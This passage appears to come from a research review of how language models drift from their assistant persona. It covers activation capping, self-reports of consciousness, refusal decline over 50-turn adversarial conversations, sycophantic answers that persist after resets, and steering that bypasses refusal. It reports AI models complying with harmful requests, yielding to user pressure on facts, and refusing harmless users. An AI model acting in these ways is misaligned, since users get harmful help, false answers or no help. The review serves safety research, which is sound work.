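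Persona vectors can help show which character a model has moved towards, because each trait has its own direction. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. The vector is again a difference in means, and subtracting it suppresses the trait.

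Chen's group also used the vectors for prediction, since a prompt that will shift a model towards a trait can have a detectable effect on the activations before the reply begins. The Assistant Axis scores, by contrast, come from replies the model has already written. A vector for malice might therefore distinguish the demon from the angel before either replies. However, a vector can only monitor a trait that someone has already named, whereas the axis can register a move towards a character nobody foresaw.

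### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop drift directly. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum score along the Assistant Axis and corrects any activation that falls below it:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum score. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5, an activation of (1, 3) scores 3, so the method adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to give (2.2, 4.6), which scores 5. Although the method is called a cap, it sets a minimum score. It leaves activations that already score 5 or more unchanged, so unlike ordinary steering, it has no effect while the model remains close to the Assistant. The method resembles a safety polytope with only one side.

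The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the scores from the role experiment and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on 1,100 harmful questions with persona jailbreaks, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the same jailbreaks had worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models in the study, so a reduction of this size would leave roughly a quarter to a third of attempts working.

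When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen no longer reinforced the user's delusions and Llama recognised the signs of distress. But the replays reused the original user messages, so they cannot show how a person would have reacted to the steadier replies.

The 60 per cent figure may somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on the same jailbreaks and capability tests used to evaluate the method. It covers only Qwen and Llama, both without step-by-step reasoning. All the jailbreaks assigned a persona, so the figure doesn't measure the effect on other kinds, such as near-gibberish strings. The capability tests also left out fiction and requested role-play, where a rule that keeps a model close to the Assistant seems most likely to interfere.

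The axis also differs between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed it separately in 31 languages for Qwen 3 32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 in Swahili to 0.91 in Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate English runs. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state scored below the English floor. Applying that floor would therefore alter the model's activations in those languages even when no drift had occurred, especially in languages with little text online.

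The direction itself transferred better across languages. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate of harmful help across nine languages from 51 to 23 per cent, and strong steering along the English axis worked about as well as steering along a language's own axis. Yoo and colleagues used machine translations that no person had checked, which may have most affected the languages with the least text.

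### Restraint in what a model says about itself

Models also moved away from the Assistant when users demanded descriptions of felt experience. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) studied such descriptions in seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Their opening prompt, which didn't mention consciousness, told the model to keep its attention on its own act of focusing. They later asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was at that moment. Comparison runs opened with a request for Roman history or for ideas about consciousness, or had no opening prompt.

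Six of the models reported experience in 66 to 100 per cent of trials after the self-referential prompt and in at most 2 per cent otherwise. Claude 4 Opus, by contrast, reported experience in every trial with no opening prompt and in 82 per cent after a prompt about Roman history, but in only 22 per cent after one on ideas about consciousness. Berg and colleagues suggest that the word "consciousness" sets off a trained disclaimer in this model and that other prompts bypass it.

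Part of the main result may have a simpler cause. The self-referential prompt also told the models to avoid abstract, third-person explanations, and the usual disclaimer is nearly that kind of explanation. None of the comparison prompts contained that instruction.

Berg and colleagues then looked for a mechanism in Llama 3.3 70B, using sparse autoencoder features associated with deception and role-play. Amplifying these features reduced the model's claims of experience, although it should have increased them if the claims were a performance. After the self-referential prompt, the model said it was conscious in 96 per cent of trials with the features suppressed and in 16 per cent with them amplified. It also scored higher on TruthfulQA when the features were suppressed than when they were amplified. The researchers argue that, taken at face value, these results imply that the model may be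 role-playing when it denies having experience.

The researchers do not conclude that the models are conscious, and they offer other explanations. A model might reproduce human self-descriptions from its training text without representing this as role-play, so the features would have nothing to detect. Suppressing the features might also partly undo training to deny consciousness. However, suppressing them had little effect on violent or other prohibited content, and it produced no claims of experience after the comparison prompts. The evidence from features covers one model, and the results for the other seven are based only on the models' written output.

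Steering can make a model more likely to agree with odd claims about itself. In control tests for *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a steered model answered yes to absurd, unrelated questions up to 12 to 16 per cent of the time. That bias is too small to explain an 80-point gap on its own.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied where models' statements about themselves come from. She favours the explanation that recent findings, including those of Berg and colleagues, show models reproducing human self-description. In her view, a model's statement is evidence about its inner state only if "I" refers to the model and the state helped cause the statement. Šekrst traced such statements through the training of small open models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared less than once per billion tokens in two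 pre-training collections, but more than 2,000 times per billion in a set of post-training dialogues.

The trained model's answers also depended on the form of the question. When Šekrst asked OLMo 2 whether it was conscious, 23 of its 25 replies were denials. When she required a one-word answer, 15 were "no" and 9 were "yes". She concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the role-play account, because the same model can play a character that claims consciousness or one that denies it. Šekrst tested far smaller models than Berg and colleagues did, so her data cannot establish what caused the claims in their study.

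Even the chat template affects what a model says about itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight open chat models about themselves with and without the template. Without it, disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" fell from 53 to 36 per cent of replies, and claims of felt experience rose from 1 to 15 per cent. The weights and questions were the same, so the template's markers for the assistant's turn evidently help produce its restraint.

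Maczan also found a direction in three models that raised or lowered the rate of disclaimers. In Qwen, a random direction lowered the rate by 25 points too, so that model's result is hard to interpret. Suppressing disclaimers mostly did not increase claims of experience.

Models' restraint in describing themselves may nevertheless share some mechanisms with refusal. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models' average rating of their own mental qualities rose from 2.17 to 4.77 on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings of animals, chatbots and other technology also rose, so the change was not specific to self-description.

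Adding a direction computed from claims and denials of consciousness raised the self-rating further, to 7.04. Šekrst objects that such a direction encodes only which kind of report the model is about to give, and is not evidence about a state behind the report. Changing refusal seems to affect self-description more than the reverse. Removing the refusal direction changed how the models in this experiment described themselves, but when Berg and colleagues altered features that changed Llama 3.3 70B's self-description, there was little effect on its output of prohibited content.

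## How long prompt-induced shifts last and whether they can be undone

After complying with one harmful request, a model may refuse the next or keep complying for the rest of the conversation, depending on how earlier text affects its later replies. If only the latest message mattered, changing the subject would restore the default behaviour. A shift can last as long as the old text stays in the input if the whole history matters, and asking the model to disregard that text may not undo it.

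### Refusal over fifty replies

Multi-turn safety tests usually stop after three to ten turns. Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran much longer conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, so both sides were equally capable. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

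In the first experiment, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every turn, and the researchers followed every branch to the model's sixth reply. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. In the second experiment, they followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request to the 51st reply. They counted messages from both sides, so these replies are at depths 11 and 101. The table shows the percentage of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

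| Model | Request | Reply 1 | Reply 6 | Reply 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Most of the decline came early. The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first and sixth replies, and by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45.

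Extra attempts alone would not produce this pattern, so the later replies did differ from the early ones. If every reply had a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, 99.5 per cent of conversations with 51 requests would contain at least one unsafe reply. But the share of safe replies at each position, which Salmani and Lewis measured, would stay at 90 per cent. They also let conversations continue after the first unsafe reply, whereas studies of attacks generally stop there.

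The study can't show how common such a decline is, because every conversation began with one of two requests. The first-turn figures also seem to depend on only 20 replies, two alternatives in each of ten runs, so a rate of 85 per cent would mean that three were unsafe. A single automatic judge scored the replies, and the increasingly hostile conversation around each one may have affected its scores. Salmani and Lewis mention scoring replies without that conversation as a check, but give no figures for it.

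Because the simulated user adapted its messages to the model's replies, less safe replies could mean that the model had become less safe or that the user had become more persuasive. To investigate, the researchers had the classifier label the user's messages too. In the conversation they present in detail, the user's messages generally became safer while the model's replies became less safe. For much of the conversation after a depth of 30 to 40, the classifier labeled about half or more of the user's messages safe.

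If replies depended only on how openly harmful the latest message was, they should also have become safer. Salmani and Lewis therefore see the pattern as consistent with an effect of conversation history, though they don't claim to have proved one. A message that asks for more detail looks harmless by itself, but it can still refer back to a harmful goal.

### The latest message and the history

*The Assistant Axis* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It concludes that a model's position between its default persona and other characters depends most strongly on the latest user message and less on where the model was before. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues took about 15,000 user messages for each model from their simulated conversations and used a small language model to turn each message into a vector that represents its meaning. They then tested how well these vectors predicted the model's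 position. The latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

The figure of 10 per cent is easy to misread, because a low figure for change is what one would expect from a model with no memory in conversations that keep to one subject. Suppose such a model's position is 8 after any coding question and 2 after any painful disclosure. Its position stays at 8 throughout a conversation made up only of coding questions, and at 2 throughout one made up only of disclosures. The message predicts the position perfectly but doesn't help predict change, because the position never changes within either conversation.

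The high figure for position doesn't rule out memory either. Even if a model ignored the latest message and responded only to the general character of the conversation so far, the latest message would still predict the model's position if each conversation kept to one subject, because the message would identify that subject. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem when they note that the user's message itself depends on the context, but they did not compare the latest message with the earlier history as predictors of position.

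Salmani and Lewis measured unsafe replies to a user with a fixed harmful goal, while Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured activations in conversations that mostly had no such goal. The two studies are therefore compatible. A model could return to its default persona when a user asks for help with code and still be more likely to answer a harmful request that it has already partly answered.

The persona study linked role-play openings to later harmful answers, but this is only weak evidence that history matters, because the role-play instruction was still in the context when the harmful question came.

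A better test keeps the final message fixed and changes only what comes before it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for refusal in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* and found that whether a model complied with the same final request depended on the dialogue history. They also observed that an explicit refusal can reinforce later ones, so history can strengthen restraint as well as weaken it.

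Either the user's messages or the model's own replies could sustain a shift. To separate the two, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed the user's messages from completed conversations while altering the model's earlier replies. Altering the replies affected later performance even after controlling for context length, and some replies had much more influence than others. The conversations involved ordinary tasks, so it remains unclear how much of the decline that Salmani and Lewis saw came from the model's earlier compliance and how much from the user's persistence.

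### What a reset undoes

If the conversation history sustains a shift, the user or developer might try to cancel its influence with a correction. The most detailed test of this is *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), which concerns factual answers. It studied seven open chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. Each model answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder test that covers many subjects, for a total of 14 model-dataset pairs.

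For each question, Shnaidman chose one of the wrong answers at random before testing any model. The simulated user first suggested that this answer might be right, then claimed to be fairly sure of it, and finally insisted on it. The model answered after each message. The user then asked it to ignore the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge. The measure of what remained is

residual effect = p(w after recovery) − p(w in a clean context)

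where w is the wrong answer that the user had promoted and p is the probability that the model gives it. The subtraction is necessary because a model may find some wrong answers plausible without any pressure.

One TruthfulQA question was who objectively makes the best burgers. In a clean context, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the correct option, that people disagree. After the user had promoted McDonald's and then asked for a reset, the model chose McDonald's. Over all 500 questions, it gave the promoted answer an average probability of 0.166 in a clean context, 0.897 under strong pressure and 0.665 after the reset. The reset removed only about a third of the 0.731 increase caused by the pressure, leaving a residual effect of 0.499.

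Other models recovered much better on the same questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, pressure raised the probability from 0.096 to 0.926, and the reset brought it back to 0.107. But on MMLU-Pro, the same model had a residual effect of 0.262, and all seven models had residual effects of at least 0.18. Perhaps a reset works less well when the model is initially unsure of the answer, although the two tests also differ in their subjects and number of options.

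Shnaidman then compared eight ways of correcting the model. To count as restored, a model-dataset pair had to meet five conditions:

- The residual effect was no more than 0.025 in either direction.
- Accuracy was no more than one percentage point below the clean baseline.
- The probability of the correct answer was no more than 0.025 below the baseline.
- Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the options, was no more than 0.1 above the baseline.
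- The probability of the model's favourite option was no more than 0.1 below the baseline.

The last two conditions prevent a correction from passing just because it makes the model uncertain about everything.

| Correction | Earlier conversation | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a reset | Kept | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | Kept | 2 |
| System instruction warns against unsupported claims | Kept | 2 |
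| Model receives a request to check the facts itself | Kept | 3 |
| Neutral summary | Replaced | 11 |
| Restated question that excludes the user's claims | Replaced | 12 |
| Reset request without the conversation | Removed | 14 |
| Original question without the conversation | Removed | 14 |

The result in the last row was guaranteed, because its prompt is the same as the one that defines the clean baseline. Shnaidman describes it as an upper bound, not a practical remedy. The row above it is slightly more informative, since it shows that the wording of the reset request does not itself disturb the answers. The count of restored pairs also excludes partial success. For example, Qwen2.5-14B had a residual effect of 0.037 on TruthfulQA after an ordinary reset, just outside the limit.

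The summaries have the most practical value because a developer could use one to shorten a conversation without losing everything in it. But in this experiment, the summary was a fixed text that mentioned a discussion of the options and left out the false claim. A model summarizing the conversation itself might repeat the claim and preserve its influence.

Removing only some of the pressuring messages was less effective. In five pairs with large residual effects, the average effect was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the most insistent message, and 0.278 without the two strongest. About 60 per cent of the full effect thus remained when only a single tentative suggestion was left, even though the user later asked for a reset. The effect fell to 0.001 only when Shnaidman removed all three messages.

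A neutral conversation of the same length left an average residual effect of −0.007 across all 14 pairs, compared with 0.303 for pressure, so length was not the cause. When the option letters changed, Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly chose the promoted answer under its new letter and chose the old letter no more often than chance, so it was not just repeating the letter from its earlier replies.

Mentioning the wrong answer without pressure also left a residual of 0.165 when the mention was neutral and 0.072 when it said the answer was incorrect or unsupported. Both are smaller than the effect of pressure, but the comparison is uneven because these conditions contained a single mention, while the pressure condition contained three user messages and the model's answers to them. Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment does not separate the effect of the user's pressure from the model's tendency to stay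 consistent with its earlier answers.

New evidence can override the old conversation. In another condition, Shnaidman kept the whole conversation but added a block of trusted evidence written from the test's reference answers. Compared with an ordinary reset, this raised accuracy from 37 to 93 per cent and reduced the share of questions on which the model followed the user's wrong answer from 41 to 4 per cent. The Bayesian account of context roughly predicts this result, since a reference answer is stronger evidence against the old text than a retraction is. However, the test was unusually favourable because the evidence nearly gave the model the answer.

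### From factual answers to refusal

No published study appears to have weakened a model's refusal over a conversation, asked the model to disregard that conversation, and compared its next reply with a clean baseline. The nearest evidence comes from much shorter texts. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) found that changing the meaning of a prompt lowered the rate of strict refusals in an open Qwen model from 29.6 to 8.3 per cent, and that cancelling the change raised it only to 19.4 per cent.

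About half of the lost refusals therefore came back. In 13 cases where refusal had not returned, Xu and colleagues replaced part of the model's activations with those from the original prompt, and the model then refused in 12 of them. Its internal state had evidently not fully recovered, even though the prompt's original meaning had been restored. This makes it plausible that refusal would also recover only partly after a correction in a conversation, but correcting one short prompt is not the same as a reset.

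Removing the entire conversation must undo the shift in refusal, as it did for the factual shift, if no stored memory remains, because the model then reads the same input as in a new conversation. Verbal corrections may also be weak at restoring refusal, as they were for facts, because they leave the old text in the input.

The sizes of these effects probably do not carry over to refusal. Shnaidman measured the probability of a single letter, while a model given a harmful request may refuse, comply or do some of each. The models in the factual test also often had low confidence in the right answer. By contrast, in most of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues examined, the model still represented the request as harmful when it complied. If that representation survives, a reminder of the rules might restore refusal more easily than a reset restores a low-confidence answer. But the reminder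 might also fail, because representing the request as harmful had not been enough to make the model refuse.

Refusal has no exact counterpart to trusted evidence, because a reference answer can settle a factual question but not whether a model should help with a request. The closest equivalent is probably a restated safety rule. Anil and colleagues placed similar warnings around many-shot prompts, but the model read them before it had complied. Someone who wants harmful help has no reason to retract anything, so the developer's software would have to add the correction.

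When pressed, models seem to adopt false answers to please the user. Complying with harmful requests would be more closely comparable if models did it for the same reason. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* treats this as a hypothesis. Testing it would require measuring separately whether the model had recognised the harm.

Pressure alone may not make models more helpful after a refusal. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) covers 5,970 conversations in which users with harmless purposes made requests that looked harmful. The 14 models' first replies met only 10.5 to 37.6 per cent of the users' harmless needs. When users explained what they wanted, the replies became more useful, and 13 of the 14 models eventually gave more useful help than they did when users stated their purpose at the start. But when users only objected that they had been misunderstood, the replies became less useful and no safer.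 These users were not seeking harmful help, so the result is only indirect evidence about the persistent user in Salmani and Lewis's study.

In the same experiment, models that flatly refused at first ended up about as harmful as the others. Their first replies did not predict how much help they would later give or how much less safe they would become in giving it.

### Whether system instructions fade

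Developers often use a system instruction, which comes before the user's first message, to make a model more restrained. Such an instruction can keep some models refusing even after researchers remove the refusal direction, so it matters whether the instruction's effect lasts.

An instruction that tells a model to show restraint could lose force in two ways. Later text might outweigh it, as in the theory of Wolf and colleagues, or it might fade as the conversation grows, even if nothing contradicts it. Neutral text would weaken restraint only in the second case.

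*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) describes a possible mechanism for fading. When a model generates a token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens so far. The study adds up the weights that go to the system instruction:

π(t) = sum of α(t, i) over the tokens i in the system instruction

Here α(t, i) is the attention weight on token i when the model is at position t. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token instruction would receive 20% of it in a 500-token context and 1% in a 10,000-token context. This dilution would depend on the number of tokens, not the number of turns.

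The share of attention going to the instruction levelled off while the model was writing within a single turn, so dilution does not explain the whole decline over a dialogue. The researchers point out that a chatbot also reads text from another speaker, unlike a model that only continues its own text. They found that weaker attention to the instruction and weaker adherence to it occurred together. They hypothesized that the first caused the second but did not establish this.

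Later experiments give mixed evidence. All the models in Shnaidman's study had a system instruction to be independent and use only factual knowledge, but three messages from a user were enough to overcome it in most pairs. A neutral conversation of the same length did not weaken it. This suggests that user pressure outweighed the instruction, at least in short conversations. But the neutral messages repeated the advice to be factual, so they may have reinforced an instruction that would otherwise have faded.

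The simulated user in Salmani and Lewis's study also had instructions, which were to remain adversarial. The increase in its safe messages might mean that those instructions came to have less effect too, or equally that the user found less explicit ways to pursue the same goal. The safety labels cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Much longer contexts have a less consistent effect, as with the padded agents in *When Refusals Fail*. When Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues placed up to 200,000 random tokens after a harmful task, the direction of the change differed between models:

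| Model | Refusal rate as padding increased to 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then rose near the model's length limit |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high |

The paper's abstract gives a final refusal rate of about 10 per cent for Grok 4 Fast, but its results section describes the rate as half its starting value, so the size of the fall is unclear. By the time the rate had fallen, the agent could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so refusing less did not mean it was helping more with harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano's success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 80 to 40 per cent. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its additional refusals.

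Length has no uniform effect on refusal, at least in these four models from 2025. Refusals did not fall in all four, as they should have if system instructions and trained restraint simply faded with length. A few agents refused only after they had begun a task, when they might already have gathered information or used a tool. A late refusal ends the agent's cooperation but cannot undo its earlier actions.

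## How stable the effects of activation steering are

Researchers can stop adding a steering vector at any time, so experiments can separately measure how long an effect lasts under continued steering and how much of it remains after the steering stops. Most of the long tests so far have steered models towards topics or ways of speaking, and only a few concern refusal.

### While the steering stays on

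In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compared six steering methods against a one-sentence system instruction in 20-turn conversations. They steered Qwen3-8B towards five topics, such as islands and mathematics, and held 30 conversations with each method. The user's follow-up questions came from a fixed list that fitted any subject. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how much it brought in the topic and how fluent it was. The table gives the percentage of replies that scored at least 1, averaged separately over the first three and last three turns.

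| Method | Topic present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System instruction | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |

With contrastive activation addition, the standard method of adding a difference-in-means vector, the share of acceptable replies fell from 36 to 10 per cent over the conversation. The model still mentioned the topic as often at the end as at the start, but it had begun to repeat itself. The share fell less steeply with Linear-AcT, which transforms activations at several layers instead of adding one vector. Of the three methods not in the table, one saw its share fall from 15 to 2 per cent, and the other two rarely produced the topic even in the first turns.

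The researchers' own method gave the best result. It starts from a difference in means and removes the parts that vary just as much between other topics, such as differences in style or length. In a separate test, using examples mostly about one subject nearly halved the score of an unfiltered vector but lowered the score of the filtered one by only 12 per cent. An impure vector might do more damage over 20 turns than in one reply, though the researchers did not examine this in the long test.

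Measuring only whether the topic appeared would have wrongly suggested that the effects of contrastive activation addition last. A long test that counts only refusals could be misleading in the same way.

The fluency figures depend on the model used as the judge. When 23 people rated 296 single replies, they ranked the methods in the same order as the judge did. But their fluency scores for individual replies correlated with the judge's at only 0.19. People gave most replies full marks, which leaves little room for correlation. The judge was equally strict at the start and end of the conversations, so its strictness does not explain the fall in fluency from 65 to 13 per cent.

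Xenos and colleagues chose the steering strength by testing first replies, but a strength that suits the first turn may be too strong for later ones. By the tenth reply, the context includes nine replies that the model wrote under steering, and the vector is still added at the same strength. Activation capping avoids this problem because it changes only activations that fall below its floor, whereas an added vector changes them whatever their level.

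### After the steering stops

Steering can leave altered activations in a conversation, as well as the text the model wrote while steered. To save time, software stores some intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which the model's attention components use when it writes later tokens. Steering at one layer changes the keys and values in the layers above it. If the software keeps them, the model can still use them after the researcher stops adding the vector.

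| What happens when steering stops | Steered text | Steered keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation simply continues | Stay | Stay |
| Software recomputes everything from the text | Stay | Go |
| Software also deletes the steered replies | Go | Go |

Comparing a continued conversation with a recomputed one would isolate the effect of the stored values, and comparing the recomputed conversation with one that lacks the steered replies would isolate the effect of the text. Even deleting those replies may not fully restore the baseline, because the user's later messages may respond to them.

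The best evidence about the role of text in refusal comes from *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), which studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before it answers. They steered the model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it refused by default, and varied what happened to the written reasoning.

| Steering during the answer | Written reasoning | Compliance |
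|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 0% |
| On | Original, kept fixed | 39–43% |
| On | None | 70% |
| On | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| Off | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

In the last case, the model was no longer being steered but read reasoning it had written under steering. It complied with 48 per cent of the requests, compared with none when it read its original reasoning. Reading this text alone therefore produced about half of the full effect.

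These figures come from one model. The steered figures appear to be the highest from a range of layers, so they may be somewhat inflated. The safety classifier used to measure compliance agreed with human labels on 86 per cent of 50 test replies, while phrase-matching missed nearly two-thirds of the refusals.

In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B to be more supportive in emotional conversations and more cooperative in negotiations. Mistral-7B played the other person, and Llama replied twice in each conversation. The researchers steered both replies, only the first, only the second, or neither.

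Human raters scored the emotional conversations from 1 to 5. The overall averages were 3.44 with both replies steered, 3.37 with only the first, 3.16 with only the second and 3.08 with neither. Conversations with only the first reply steered sounded the most natural. Steering one reply seems to push later replies in the same direction through the model's attention to the earlier conversation. Chebrolu and colleagues call this "representational momentum".

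The data do not yet establish such momentum. None of the differences between these four conditions was statistically significant, and each condition had at most 38 rated items. About 78 per cent of replies had positive sentiment whether the researchers steered both replies or neither, so steering did not produce that sentiment. In the negotiations, steering both replies gave nearly the same wording as steering only the second. If the effect of steering the first reply had carried forward, the wording would probably have differed, although Chebrolu and colleagues note that the second reply may already have reached a ceiling.

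After-effects can also build up within a single reply. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), Kwon, Lim and colleagues steered a model towards refusing a harmful request and then gradually towards explaining itself and offering a safe alternative. At every token, just before steering the activation again, they measured its cosine similarity to the refusal direction. The similarity began at 0.08 to 0.10, fell below zero after about 25 tokens and settled near −0.05.

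The layers below the point of steering receive no vector. If the method steers at that one layer only, earlier steering can affect this measurement only through the words already written. The decline is therefore consistent with the text carrying the effect forward, but an ordinary refusal might also drift from declining to explaining without any steering. The opening words also seem to matter. When the researchers steered only towards refusal for the first sentence and then switched abruptly to steering towards offering an alternative, the replies almost never offered one.

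### From chat to agents

Developers usually choose a steering strength by testing single replies in a chat. The same model may later work as an agent, which follows a set format, calls tools and reads their results over several turns. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether steering that induces or bypasses refusal has the same effect at a given strength in both settings.

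An obvious way to compare steering in the agent and in chat is to divide its effect in the agent by its effect in chat at one chosen strength. This ratio is unreliable because it depends on the strength chosen. Suppose, as an invented example, that steering has half its full effect at a strength of 5 in chat and 3 in the agent, and that the two curves are otherwise identical.

| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect in agent | Agent ÷ chat |
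|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 50% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 50% | 88% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 95% | 99% | 1.04 |

The difference between the settings is the same throughout, but a researcher would report a fourfold amplification after testing only at strength 3 and almost none after testing only at strength 8. In all five cases where Pinto calculated the amplification ratio, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For one kind of steering in Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 10 down to 0.84.

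Pinto therefore measured the whole curve in each setting and compared the strengths that gave half the full effect.

| Model | Steering | Half-effect strength in agent, as a share of chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Induces refusal | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Induces refusal | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Bypasses refusal | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Induces refusal | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Induces refusal | 62% |
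| Qwen2.5-7B | Bypasses refusal | 36% |

The steering vectors still worked in agents, and their fitted maximum effect was almost the same as in chat. But the strength needed for half that effect fell in most cases, stayed about the same in Qwen2.5-3B and rose in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who reinforced refusal in a Llama agent with a strength tested in chat would therefore get a weaker effect than in chat. In a Gemma agent, a strength tested in chat would steer too strongly, increasing the risk that the model refuses harmless requests or writes less fluently.

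The upward shift is the least certain result. It comes from one model, and its confidence interval reaches zero under a stricter rule about which steering strengths to include. Pinto left out two further cases. One of them, in OLMo-2-7B, would have shown a much larger upward shift, but the agent's replies had become incoherent at high strengths, which turned the fitted curve upside down.

Stored activations cannot explain the shifts, because Pinto's software recomputed the whole conversation at every turn. The overall size of the activations cannot explain them either. Activations were smaller in the agent in all five cases measured, which would move every curve in the same direction, but the actual shifts went in both directions. Pinto designed an experiment to find the cause by editing the agent's format, but did not run it.

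The additive model of prompts and steering predicts roughly this pattern, since an agent's instructions would change how much steering it takes to reach the halfway point. It also predicts that the whole curve shifts sideways by the same amount. Pinto found that a sideways shift fitted the agent data better than a vertical stretch, but in three of five cases the upper and lower parts of the curve moved by different amounts, so simple addition is a fair first approximation but not exact.

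Adding one harmless exchange before a harmful request is a much smaller change of setting, and it had less effect on a related signal. Kwon and colleagues use the average cosine similarity to the refusal direction to decide when their method should act. In Llama-3.1-8B, this signal was positive for 186 of 200 harmful requests (93.0 per cent) when each came alone, and for 179 (89.5 per cent) when a harmless question on a related subject and its answer came first. The researchers did not report refusal rates with and without the earlier exchange. One exchange is also much shorter than the long conversations in which refusal has weakened most.

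### Signs of resistance

A steered model sometimes corrects itself while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain 38 everyday subjects and used sparse autoencoder features to steer them towards unrelated topics. They set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

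In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The second attempt was mostly about probability, with a stray reference to a law of optics, and scored 75, up from 0 for the first.

Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted its answer in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8 per cent the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families each improved on their first attempt in less than 1 per cent of steered responses. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 responses. These figures count only explicit corrections, so they would exclude any response in which a model returned to the subject without saying so.

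McKenzie and colleagues tested whether a steered model corrects itself because it detects the steering or because it reads its own off-topic words. They gave the opening of a steered response to the same model without steering and let it continue. Without steering, the model tried to correct the response in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases and almost always succeeded. With steering, it tried in 2 to 3 per cent of cases and succeeded about half the time. Reading the text is therefore enough to prompt a correction, and steering makes corrections rarer and less likely to succeed.

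A further control examined why the model stays on the subject after correcting itself. On-topic text makes more on-topic text likely, so the correction might work merely by adding some. The researchers took 447 episodes and scored three kinds of steered text for relevance:

- with no on-topic text before it, 8.7 out of 100
- after an on-topic passage as long as the model's correction, 30.4
- the model's own text after it had corrected itself, 54.5

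Ordinary on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal process that the correction triggers. The comparison may also make the model look better than it is, because the study's definition of the phenomenon implies that all 447 episodes were successful corrections. If so, the researchers selected the third group for doing well.

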